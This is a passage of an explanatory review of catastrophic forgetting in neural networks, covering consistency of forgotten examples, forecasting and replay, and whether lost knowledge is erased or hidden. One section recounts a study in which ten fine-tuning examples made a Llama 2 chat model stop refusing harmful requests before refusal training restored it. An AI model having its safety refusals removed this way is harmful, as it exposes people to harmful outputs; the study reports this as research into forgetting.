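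Daga and Ramu also found that an image's loss after the first five epochs predicted its forgetting rate, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.50. Those epochs train only the output layer, on top of the same pretrained features, so an image's early loss should be similar in every run. If early loss were identical across runs and were the only thing two runs had in common, the forgetting rates in those runs would correlate at roughly the square of these figures, or 0.09 to 0.25.

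Even the corrected correlations are well below Toneva and colleagues' 0.89. One reason may be that they tracked images for 200 epochs, against at most 50 here, and a shorter record gives a noisier estimate of each image's tendency to be forgotten. Putting $k = 1/4$ in the formula above reduces 0.89 to about 0.67, but this is only a rough guide because it assumes that forgetting is equally likely throughout training. The exponential curve also fitted one of the two networks poorly, which adds noise to that network's rates.

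Daga and Ramu used the forgetting rates to decide which images to show a network more often, favoring those it was most likely to have forgotten. This schedule never significantly beat random order, and on the bird photographs one network did better with random order (77.5% against 76.3%). They attributed the failure to forgetting varying randomly from run to run. But given the corrected correlations, the rates from an earlier run should help somewhat to predict forgetting in a later one. That weakens their explanation, and the schedule itself may be at fault.

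### Do different kinds of network lose the same images?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns how hard images are to learn, which is related to forgetting but distinct from it. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures difficulty by how many layers a network needs before its answer settles. The measure was highly consistent across random seeds and types of network, though difficulty scores from two networks designed for images were more similar to each other than to those from a simpler network.

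Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared many such scores. The scores were noisy in single runs but correlated strongly with one shared notion of difficulty. Some examples, however, were much harder for some kinds of network than for others, and Kwok and colleagues could identify a network's type from its results on a few of these examples.

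Direct comparisons of forgetting show less agreement. Daga and Ramu compared ResNet-18, a network that scans an image with small filters, with DeiT-Small, a transformer that relates patches of the image to one another. For each network, they listed the 10% of images it forgot fastest. The two lists shared about half of their images for the retinal scans and a quarter for the birds, where chance alone would give about a tenth.

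Some of this disagreement is noise that would also appear between two networks of the same type. If each type has its own stable pattern and every run adds independent noise, dividing the correlation between types by the correlation between seeds of the same type estimates how similar the patterns are.

| Score | Correlation between seeds | Correlation between types of network |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting time (Maini and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.63 |
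| Forgetting rate (Daga and Ramu) | 0.37–0.59 | 0.20–0.41 |

The estimate for forgetting time is 0.63/0.81, or about 0.78. The estimate for the forgetting rate is roughly 0.6, using the middle of each range. Different types of network therefore share much of their pattern of forgetting, but not all of it.

Networks agree most about extreme cases. Maini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between types of network for the examples forgotten first, many of which had wrong labels. Daga and Ramu's two networks also agreed better on which bird species were fragile (0.40 to 0.60) than on which individual photographs were. In both cases the networks may agree because of something simple that any competent network would learn, such as a wrong label or a close resemblance between species.

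### What a clean test needs

Two training runs might forget different examples because some examples are lost only after training on certain new data, because the runs differ by chance, or because the measurement is unreliable. A clean test has to separate these explanations.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on 1,023 mathematics problems. The model's answers varied between tries, and they called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of tries. When they tested one fixed model twice with 32 tries per problem, the two lists of hard problems had an overlap of 0.80. Lists from separately trained models had an overlap of 0.75, so repeating the measurement alone produced about 81% of the disagreement that one might have attributed to training.

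With few tries, the labels depend largely on luck. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 17% chance of going unsolved in eight tries. Chakma and colleagues estimate that raising the overlap between two lists to 0.90 would take 242 tries per problem. The rule for combining runs mattered even more. With the same five training runs, one rule gave 74 hard problems and another gave 228.

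Chakma and colleagues studied learning, but the same problem affects forgetting in language models, because identifying a lost answer takes two measurements, one before the new training and one after. Image classifiers usually give the same answer every time, so their noise comes from training rather than from testing.

The seed needs care too, because it controls several things. In Tamajo and colleagues' replay experiments, it set the starting weights, the randomness of each training step, the weights of newly added outputs and the choice of images to replay. If one run replays a photograph and another does not, the photograph may survive only in the first, regardless of how fragile it is. In Daga and Ramu's first experiments, the seed also decided which images were in the training set. A clean test would fix all of these except the one under study and compare the same individual examples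 across runs.

To find out which examples a particular model will lose, one should start every run from that model. If the question is whether fragility belongs to the data, one should instead train a new network on the old data for each run, because an image may have a small margin in one network by accident and a large one in another. In both cases, the test should include only the examples that the network got right before the new training.

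The new task is the factor that the question turns on. Suppose the forgetting of old example $j$ after new task $i$ in run $s$ is

$$z_{ijs} = a_j + b_{ij} + e_{ijs}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the fragility of the example itself, $b_{ij}$ is the effect of this new task on this example, and $e_{ijs}$ is chance. Let their variances across examples be $A$, $B$ and $E$. If the three parts are independent, two runs with the same new task correlate at $(A+B)/(A+B+E)$, and two runs with different new tasks correlate at $A/(A+B+E)$. Dividing the second figure by the first removes the chance part and leaves

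$$\frac{A}{A+B},$$

the share of reproducible forgetting that belongs to the example alone. If the correlation is 0.8 between seeds and 0.2 between tasks, the share is a quarter. If both correlations are 0.8, the new task makes no difference to which examples the network loses.

None of the image studies above provides both figures. Toneva and colleagues, and Daga and Ramu, had no new task, and Maini and colleagues always drew the new data from the same source as the old. The new tasks also have to be varied. If they all contain correctly labeled cats, a mislabeled cat will seem easily forgotten whatever is learned next, because learning any of these tasks would lead the model to contradict its label. Jin and Ren's association matrix covers 85 different new tasks, so it allows this comparison for language models.

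## Can losses be forecast from earlier losses?

A forecast of forgetting can be based solely on which examples earlier training damaged, without using the content of the old or new data. Film recommendation services often work this way, predicting a viewer's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes without analysing the film. Jin and Ren applied the same technique to their association matrix of new tasks and old examples. The similarity measures they tried explained almost none of the matrix's entries, but the entries follow fairly simple patterns.

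### Rank in a small matrix

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on three new tasks, starting from the original model each time, and measures the rise in loss on four old examples.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Task 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Every entry in the matrix is the product of a severity for the task (1, 2 or 3) and a susceptibility for the example (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4), so the matrix has *rank one*. The model forgets D most and A least after every task, and only the amount varies. One measurement is enough to predict the rest of a new row. If a fourth task raises the loss on A by 0.25, its severity is 2.5, and the forecasts for B, C and D are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

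A second pattern, added to the first, raises A by 0.3 and lowers D by 0.3. It applies in full to task 1, not at all to task 2 and in reverse to task 3.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Task 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

This matrix has rank two, so forecasting a new row requires two measurements. Task 1 now raises the loss most on A, and the other two tasks raise it most on D. If a fourth task raises the loss on both A and D by 0.5, the only fit has a severity of 2 on the first pattern and 1 on the second, which gives forecasts of 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. A rank-one forecast from A alone would put the severity at 5 and predict a rise of 2.0 on D, four times the actual rise.

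In general, a rank-$r$ approximation describes each entry as a sum of $r$ such products:

$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}.$$

If the number of patterns $r$ equals the number of tasks, the formula can reproduce any matrix exactly, so an approximation is informative only if $r$ is much smaller.

### How simple the real patterns are

Jin and Ren measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the entries that the approximation reproduces. For the two OLMo models with 85 tasks and 141,876 old passages, one pattern gave an $R^2$ above 0.5 and three together gave more than 0.69. In a random matrix of the same shape, three patterns would reproduce only about 3/85, or 3.5%, of the variation.

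Jin and Ren compared families of models on a smaller set of 19 tasks, again using three patterns to approximate the forgetting. $R^2$ was above 0.88 for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 0.75 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and about 0.65 for its successor, OLMo2, so the more capable models had more complicated patterns of forgetting. To look for a possible reason, they trained small networks on digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, then fine-tuned them on a single new rotation. The networks forgot more when the new rotation fell outside the original range, and one pattern then gave an $R^2$ above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for rotations inside the range. A model that has already learned much of what a new task requires may therefore forget less uniformly.

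Raising the learning rate to 2.5 times its usual value made the 7-billion-weight OLMo forget much more on every passage, and raised the $R^2$ for two patterns from 0.70 to 0.93.

$R^2$ at rank one can be high even when no example is much more fragile than the others. If all four examples in the first table had a susceptibility of 0.25, one pattern would still fit perfectly, because all the variation would come from the severity of the tasks. The published $R^2$ therefore doesn't measure how much of the forgetting depends on the example alone.

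Three patterns also miss some of the reproducible variation. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo, the correlation of 0.94 between random seeds implies that chance accounts for roughly 6% of the variation. Three patterns leave about 25% unexplained in that model, so about a fifth of the variation is reproducible but too complicated for three patterns to capture.

Some of the patterns have a recognisable meaning. In the larger OLMo, one pattern concerned pages from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. The model forgot them less when it learned to summarise and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. In the smaller OLMo, one pattern was strongest for three tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so similar new tasks damaged similar sets of passages. But of the eight patterns that Jin and Ren examined this way, only the Stack Overflow one corresponded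 to a particular kind of old text.

### Filling in a new row

Jin and Ren forecast forgetting using a matrix with a row for each new task and a column for each old example. They first fine-tune the model on a new task, then measure forgetting on 30 old examples chosen at random. They use *matrix completion* to estimate the rest of the new row from these 30 entries and the rows for earlier tasks. The method still requires fine-tuning, but it avoids running the new model on tens of thousands of old examples.

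They compared three ways to fill in the row. The *additive* model predicts each entry as the sum of one number for the task and one for the old example. It uses the 30 known entries only to estimate the new task's severity, so it ranks the old examples in the same order for every task. *Nearest neighbours* finds the earlier tasks that did similar damage to the 30 examples and averages their rows. *Matrix factorisation* fits the formula above with five patterns and uses the known entries to estimate the new task's mixture of them.

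A fourth method forecasts losses from text. A program converts the new task and each old example into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, and learns from past losses which pairs of task and example lead to forgetting.

The main test used a 7-billion-weight OLMo model already trained to follow instructions, and counted answers that went from right to wrong. The familiar tasks were held-out tasks from collections that also supplied the training rows, such as tests of school and university subjects, and the unfamiliar tasks came from other collections. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten random choices of the 30 examples. Random guessing would score about 0.064.

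| Method | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.558 | 0.436 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.569 | 0.441 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.582 | 0.429 |
| Text embeddings | 0.555 | 0.430 |

The additive model came within 0.024 of the best score, even though it assumes that the order of risk among examples is the same for every task. Most of what these methods can forecast therefore comes from how easily each example is forgotten regardless of the task and how much forgetting the task causes overall.

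The new task could still matter a lot despite the small gain, because a forecaster can use a task-specific pattern only if earlier tasks have revealed it and the known entries are enough to recognise it. The score for guessing implies that the model lost between 3% and 6% of its old answers, so 30 known entries would contain only one or two losses.

The results for rises in loss support the same conclusion. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo, five patterns instead of one reduced the typical forecasting error by only 2%, although extra patterns describe the existing matrix much better. In MPT, matrix factorisation reduced the error by 22% compared with the additive model. Part of that gain may come from severity multiplying the damage instead of adding to it, as in the first table. That would not change the order of the examples.

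On unfamiliar tasks, matrix factorisation lost its lead in the main test, but it still predicted rises in loss with the smallest error for MPT and the 7-billion-weight OLMo. The patterns it had learned carried over in some models but not in others.

Adding text embeddings to the record of earlier losses raised the best score on familiar tasks slightly, to 0.594. Jin and Ren suggest that the text reveals specific contradictions that don't show up in the loss record, such as two documents that state opposite facts.

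### A learned forecaster

In their earlier study, Jin and Ren forecast the effect of correcting a single wrong answer. The rule that flags whatever the model has often forgotten before had beaten their kernel forecast whenever training changed more than the output layer. They therefore built a forecaster that starts from that record and adjusts it for the question being corrected. It estimates the probability of losing old example $x_j$ after a correction to $x_i$ as

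$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(h(x_j)\cdot h(x_i) + b_j\big), \qquad b_j = \log\frac{\text{past corrections that lost } x_j}{\text{past corrections that did not}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $h$ is a second language model that converts an example into a list of numbers. Training on past corrections adjusts $h$ until the products match the observed losses. If the model lost an example after 5 of 100 past corrections, $b_j$ is log(5/95), or −2.94. A product of zero leaves the forecast at 5%, and a product of 3 raises it to 51%.

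This forecaster beat the frequency rule in every setting. It raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.67 when training updated all of BART0's weights, but only from 0.41 to 0.43 for the 3-billion-weight FLAN-T5 with LoRA.

A test on unfamiliar tasks shows what the forecaster had learned. The scores are for BART0.

| Forecast | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency rule | 0.60 | 0.46 |
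| Learned representations with the record | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Learned representations alone | 0.74 | 0.35 |

On familiar tasks, removing the record ($b_j$) made almost no difference. The same old examples appear in training and testing, so $h$ can learn which of them are fragile without the record. On unfamiliar tasks, the learned representations did worse than the frequency rule when the record was removed and only slightly better when it was included.

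Jin and Ren also tested the forecaster on many corrections in a row, although they had trained it on single corrections to the original model. Its precision stayed steady, but its recall fell because the model lost more and more examples that the forecaster had not flagged.

### Replay guided by forecasts

A forecast is useful for replay if the examples it picks work better than randomly chosen ones. In the same study, Jin and Ren corrected a model's errors one after another and mixed a few old examples into the training every five or ten steps. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy on old examples the model had lost by the end. The last row gives the result of replaying examples that the model is known to forget, which an engineer can find only by training the model and testing it on the whole pool.

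| Examples replayed | BART0, whole model | FLAN-T5 780 million, LoRA | FLAN-T5 780 million, whole model | FLAN-T5 3 billion, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Random | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Frequency rule | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| Learned forecast | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Truly forgotten | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

On BART0 the learned forecast closed 85% of the gap between random replay and replay of the truly forgotten examples, while the frequency rule closed 23%. The F1 score does not fully predict this benefit. The trainable version of the kernel forecast scored almost the same as the frequency rule on BART0 (0.57 against 0.56), yet replay based on it cut the drop to 1.8. A likely reason is that the frequency rule picks the same examples for every correction, so replay never protects examples that are at risk only from a particular correction.

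Jin and Ren measured these drops on the pool that supplied the replayed examples, so the model retrained directly on some of its test questions. Separate validation data showed the same trend.

The association study used a stricter test, with 10,000 old passages that were never replayed. Jin and Ren made passages with larger forecast losses more likely to enter the replay batches, so that a passage with a forecast rise 0.1 higher than another's was 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Forecasts from matrix factorisation reduced forgetting significantly compared with random replay in most of the setups. Measuring the 30 known entries took an extra fine-tuning run without replay. A variant that needed less computation used random replay for the first tenth of training and then measured the 30 entries, which gave a significant improvement in three setups.

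The benefit of forecast-guided replay did not clearly extend to other abilities. Fine-tuning the instruction-following OLMo on four further tasks lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 39.9 to 21.0. The score was also 21.0 with random replay, and 21.1 with forecast-guided replay.

*Replay on Demand* (2026) studies further pretraining on new domains. A fixed amount of replay reduced forgetting overall, but the sources of old text that were forgotten most without replay were generally still forgotten most with it. The paper's proposed method concentrates replay on the sources where forgetting is worst.

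### Prediction without explanation

A susceptibility estimated from past losses summarises those losses but does not explain them. Example D in the first table could have a susceptibility of 0.4 because the model gets it right by only a small margin, because its label is wrong, or because new tasks tend to reuse the weights it depends on. To fix the problem, an engineer would need to know which, since it is better to correct a mislabeled example than to protect it from being forgotten.

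The record also reflects only the kind of training that produced it. Jin and Ren found that forgetting with replay correlated at about 0.8 with forgetting without it, compared with 0.94 between seeds. Forecasts based on runs without replay therefore become somewhat less accurate once replay begins.

Jin and Ren don't explain why a few patterns suffice, but Hidekel and Raviv (2026) suggest part of an answer in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*. They start from the kernel formula that Doan and colleagues used for a whole training run. In it, the old examples' kernel determines how easily the old outputs move in each direction. A direction here is a combination of changes across all the outputs. The outputs usually move much more easily in a few directions than in the rest. If most new tasks push the old outputs along the same few directions, each row of an association matrix will be a mixture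 of a few patterns.

Hidekel and Raviv trained a small network on one set of handwritten digits and then another. Of 500 directions, one accounted for 78% of the squared change in the network's outputs on the first set, and four accounted for 90%. When they replaced the network's errors on the second set with random errors of the same size and recalculated the change, it took 217 directions to account for 90%. The concentration therefore depended on the particular errors and not on the kernel alone.

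This supports the idea that the damage is simple, but not that it is always the same. The experiments compared one old task with one new task at a time and measured changes in outputs, not in loss, so they don't directly explain why 85 different tasks should share patterns. The vulnerable directions also turned over four more tasks, by an average of 26 degrees for digits and 34 degrees for CIFAR-10 photographs, which suggests a record of past losses goes out of date as a model keeps learning.

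### When no record exists

Building the association matrix for OLMo took 85 fine-tuning runs, each followed by a test on all the old passages. Without these test results, a forecaster needs another way to tell which passages are easily forgotten.

One possible predictor is how well the model knew an example before instruction tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-weight OLMo2 that was instruction-tuned and then trained on 52 million tokens of chemistry data. On 50,000 of the instruction-tuning examples, forgetting rose steadily with the base model's loss on them. This trend is in averages over groups of examples, which hide how much individual examples vary. The experiment used only one new data set, so it also can't show that the same examples would be easily forgotten under other training.

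A single trial run on the new data can also help forecast losses. Su and Zhang declared a fact safe if its margin stayed above about 0.67 throughout a trial run, meaning that later runs with the data in a different order should lose it at most 5% of the time. The rule held in all 71 new combinations of model, data and settings, but it covered only 12% of the facts that survived the trial run. A more generous rule, which judged a whole combination by its typical margin relative to the expected noise, made no errors in 41 earlier combinations but failed in 6 of the 71 new ones.

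Users of released models usually have even less information, since they see only the old and new versions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, point out that Jin and Ren's forecasts do not directly apply to this case because they rely on repeated fine-tuning runs. Sheng and Lu tested signals that a user can compute from the two versions, using five pairs of successive releases with 7 to 9 billion weights. They scored each signal by how often it gave a lost answer a higher risk than a retained one, so guessing scores 0.5.

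Forecasting losses from the old version's low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 0.54 to 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.44 to 0.64 on a small set of programming problems. Using the new version's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on the multiple-choice test if the user already knew which old answers had been right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 otherwise. For harder mathematics and programming, measures of how differently the two versions rated the same answer often improved the forecast, though no measure was best for every update.

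Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. After one update to Gemma, this recovered 29% of the lost answers to programming problems and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. After an update to Llama, it recovered 31% on another programming test but gave no clear net gain, because sending a question back also loses the correct answer if only the new version gets it right.

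## Is a forgotten example erased or only out of reach?

For the forecasts in the last section, an old answer is lost when the model stops giving it or when its loss rises. Neither measure shows whether the network still holds the information behind the answer. An answer is *erased* if training has removed that information from the weights. It is *hidden* if the information is still there but the network itself no longer gives the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers try to bring an answer back without supplying it again. Much of the dispute is over whether a given test does this or teaches the answer a second time.

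### Savings

The oldest test comes from psychology. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured what remained of a forgotten list by how much faster he could relearn it, which he called *savings*. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied the idea to McCloskey and Cohen's adding network. They trained it on sums with a 1 for 40 epochs and then on sums with a 2 for 40 more, after which it got only 12.5% of the first set right. Then they trained it on the first set again, mixed with sums that include a 3. Its accuracy on the first set reached 86.3% after three epochs and 97.5% after five.

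Those scores alone don't show savings, because a network that has learned many sums may learn any new sum quickly. The 3s, which the network had never seen, serve as the comparison. Over the first five epochs it did about as well on the 3s as on the 1s, and it did clearly better on the 1s only over the first 25. A fresh network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally well, so the 3s were not harder. The network had retained something of the old sums, but much less than the jump from 12.5% to 97.5% suggests.

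In the same paper, a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words was then trained 20 times on "pint", which raised its error on "tint". Two trials on "tint" were then enough to bring that error below its original level. But those trials supplied the correct answer, and the paper includes no comparison with a word the network had never learned.

*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* summarises work by researchers who all measured forgetting by savings, or how much faster a network relearns lost items than it first learned them. Their remedies therefore made relearning faster, but may not have reduced the number of items lost.

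### Linear probes

Most recent work uses a *linear probe*, a new output layer trained on top of a frozen network. Researchers run the old task's training examples through the network and train the probe to predict the correct labels from the activity of the last hidden layer. The probe's accuracy on the old task's test examples measures how well a linear classifier can still separate the old classes. Researchers measure forgetting inside the network by comparing this accuracy with that of a probe trained just after the network learned the task.

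Suppose cats produce the features (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and the output layer maps the first feature to "cat" and the second to "dog". If later training swaps the two features but leaves the output layer unchanged, the network gets every cat and dog wrong. A probe trained on the swapped features would get them all right.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, trained an image network on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and tested it with the task of each image given. Its output accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe still scored 64.8%. Quadrupling the network's width hardly changed the output accuracy (21.2%) but raised the probe's to 70.5%.

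They also repeated the two-task experiment in which Ramasesh and colleagues had found large changes in the layers near the output. In the top block of one network, the activity patterns before and after the second task had a similarity of only 0.22, where 1 means identical. The probe's accuracy there fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, so most of the change did not make the old classes harder to separate.

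### Why the output needs more replay than the features

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call the drop in the network's own accuracy *shallow forgetting* and the drop in probe accuracy *deep forgetting*. They measured both with replay stores of different sizes, in networks trained from scratch and in pretrained ones. A small store prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting shrank much more slowly as the store grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output layer. Pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting even with very little replay.

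One explanation for the gap is that the output layer trains on only a few stored images of each old class. Long training squeezes the features of these images towards a single point, while the features of the other old images remain spread out. Many boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, and nothing in training favours the one that also suits the rest.

Suppose the stored images of class A have features (1, 0), those of class B have features (−1, 0), and the network answers "A" when the weighted sum of the features is positive. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.8) both classify every stored image correctly. An old image of A that is not in the store has features (1, −2). Its output is 1 with the first weights and −0.6 with the second, so only the first network classifies it correctly. The image's features are the same in both cases, and whether it is lost depends on the second weight,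 which the stored data do not determine. Two training runs could easily end with different second weights and lose different images.

Without replay, a class that is only out of reach can be erased if training goes on long enough. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that late in training, under idealised assumptions, the new task stops changing the features along directions it does not use, and what is left of an old class lies in those directions. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight at each step, then multiplies the old class's average feature by $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With the values they used for one image network, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, about 37% of it would remain after 100,000 steps.

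### How much a new output layer recovers

Trivedi and Melwani (2026) argue in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* that forgetting is mainly a failure of access. They trained a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with no replay or other protection. The table gives accuracy on the first task. The first four rows are for linear probes, each reading the output of one block.

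| Classifier | Just after the first task | After all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on block 1 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| Probe on block 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| Probe on block 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Probe on block 4 | 0.616 | 0.468 |
| The network's own output | 0.548 | 0.000 |

Trivedi and Melwani then replaced the output layer with a new one, trained on the first task's data while the rest of the network stayed frozen. This scored 0.415, or 76% of the original accuracy of 0.548. Elsewhere the paper gives the original accuracy as 0.630, which would make the recovery 66%. A new linear output layer on a frozen network is a linear probe, so this result is not independent of the probe result, though they present it as a stronger test.

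Part of the gap between the network's score of 0.000 and the probes' 0.468 may exist because the probes had an easier choice, with only the first task's ten classes to pick from. Guessing among those ten would score 0.10, so the network was evidently giving these pictures labels from later tasks, as expected from the classifier drift described earlier.

Trivedi and Melwani tried to restore the answers without using old examples. They took the weight change from the original training and added a multiple of it to the final weights, but accuracy stayed near chance.

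### Sorting concepts

A probe gives one score for a whole task, but Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, look at individual concepts within a task. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A single number often responds to one recurring visual pattern, such as penguins or brown furry objects, and they treat each number as a stand-in for a concept. They train the autoencoder on the old task and then keep it fixed, so that they can follow the same concepts through later training.

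A concept counts as active if its number is above its average on at least 5% of the old training images. After the new training, every concept that was active falls into one of these categories. The last three categories divide the concepts that seem to have been deleted.

| Category | What happens to the concept |
|---|---|
| Retained | It is still active |
| Seemingly deleted | It is no longer active |
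| Recovered | It becomes active again after a linear translation of the new activity into the old |
| Decodable | It stays inactive, but a linear classifier can predict from the new activity which images had it (F1 above 0) |
| Lost | Translation does not restore it, and the classifier's F1 is exactly 0 |

The experiments covered four training methods on two tasks of five CIFAR-10 classes each and on similar tasks from Tiny-ImageNet. With ordinary training, CIFAR-10 accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. With learning without forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new images, it fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%. Ordinary training and EWC seemingly deleted the largest shares of concepts. Translation brought many of these concepts back, and it reduced the deleted share almost to zero for learning without forgetting on two Tiny-ImageNet tasks.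 One concept for bison on grass was active on 76 images before it disappeared and on 77 after translation.

Over ten tasks, seemingly deleted concepts became more common. They also became harder to decode with ordinary training, but their decodability hardly changed with the Learning without Forgetting method.

Filus and colleagues found no lost concepts, but their test for loss is nearly impossible to meet. If a concept is present in a tenth of the images, a classifier that flags half of all images at random has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is 0.17, which is enough for the concept to count as decodable. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the concept, is more informative because guessing scores 0.5. For a bird concept under ordinary training, it was 0.88 although the F1 was only 0.44, so the concept had probably survived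 in part. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean only marginal recovery.

### Does a probe reveal or relearn?

A probe is trained on labelled examples from the old task. It can succeed because the network has kept what it learned from that task, or because the network's features are good enough for the probe to learn the task afresh from the labels. Even a network never trained on the task may have such features.

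Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, tested this on 19 tasks, each with five classes of photographs. They argue that forgetting should be measured against what the network gained from the task. Their measure, *relative forgetting*, is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy lost since training on the task}}{\text{accuracy gained by training on the task}}.$$

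In an invented example, a network's own accuracy on a task is 0.20 before training on it, 0.85 afterwards and 0.25 at the end. A probe of its features scores 0.70, 0.85 and 0.72 at the same points. The output gained 0.65 from the task and then lost 0.60, so its relative forgetting is 92%. The probe gained 0.15 and lost 0.13, which is 87%. The features look robust only if the absolute losses are compared. In the experiments, too, both the output and the probe lost nearly everything they had gained, except on the first few tasks.

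For each of the first nine tasks, Hess and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sequence without that task. Right after the task, a probe scored between 0.12 and 0.23 higher on the network trained with it than on the network trained without it. By the end of the sequence, this advantage was between 0.001 and 0.023, about as large as the errors. Most of what a probe finds after long training is therefore general knowledge of photographs that the network also learns from the other tasks.

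This weakens the case for hidden knowledge in image networks. The main figures from Davari and colleagues and from Trivedi and Melwani are for the first task, where probe accuracy falls least because that task teaches general features that every later task repeats. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure deep forgetting by the absolute drop in probe accuracy, so the objection also applies to their result about small stores. Filus and colleagues fit their translation to old images, which raises the same question.

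After all ten tasks, the probes on the first two blocks in Trivedi and Melwani's table did better on the first task than the whole network ever had. At least some of their accuracy must therefore come from information that the network's output never used. A probe shows that a classifier could read the answer from the network's activity, but not that the network once did so or could easily do so again.

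### Restoring answers in language models

Changing the prompt avoids the problem of relearning because it involves no training. Kotha and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore capabilities a language model seemed to have lost (recounted in Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026, *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*). If the new prompt recovers an answer without giving it away, the weights must still contain that answer. Failed prompts cannot prove that an answer is gone, because another prompt might still recover it.

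Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, restored abilities with brief training. They began with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten epochs of training on ten examples that taught it to be an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals written by the original model, and it again refused about 99%. None of these ten examples came from the original safety training.

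Ten examples can hardly contain everything the safety training taught. But refusing may be a simple habit that any capable model can learn from ten examples. Giving the same ten to a model that never had safety training would test this.

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment rules out relearning much more firmly, because it uses facts the model could not learn from any other source. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them and trained it to answer questions about the same people. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people it had not seen before. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps.

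To test for hidden knowledge, they took copies of the model at many points in training, trained each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so this practice could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not supply the missing facts. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100% for copies taken in the first 150 steps, and 96% for copies taken at the end of the new training.

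Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*, a drop in performance while the underlying knowledge remains. They attribute it to a loss of *task alignment*, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. EWC raised final accuracy on the old questions only from 11% to 13%. Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early raised it to 44%, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. Palit and colleagues found a clearer case, in which the model lost some old facts and then partly recovered them while training only on new ones.

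The biographies are an unusually clean case because the learning rate was very low and the model had learned the old facts almost perfectly. The 96% also doesn't apply to abilities that draw on many related examples, where it is hard to distinguish restoring what the model had learned from teaching it again.

### Two kinds of loss in one list

When a model gets old answers wrong, some may be hidden and others erased, in proportions that depend on when it is tested. In the biography experiment, the model got about 11 of every 100 old answers right by the end, and a reminder could raise that to 96. So about 85 of the 89 wrong answers were hidden and about 4 were erased, or at least that reminder could not recover them. After 150 steps, practically all the wrong answers were hidden.

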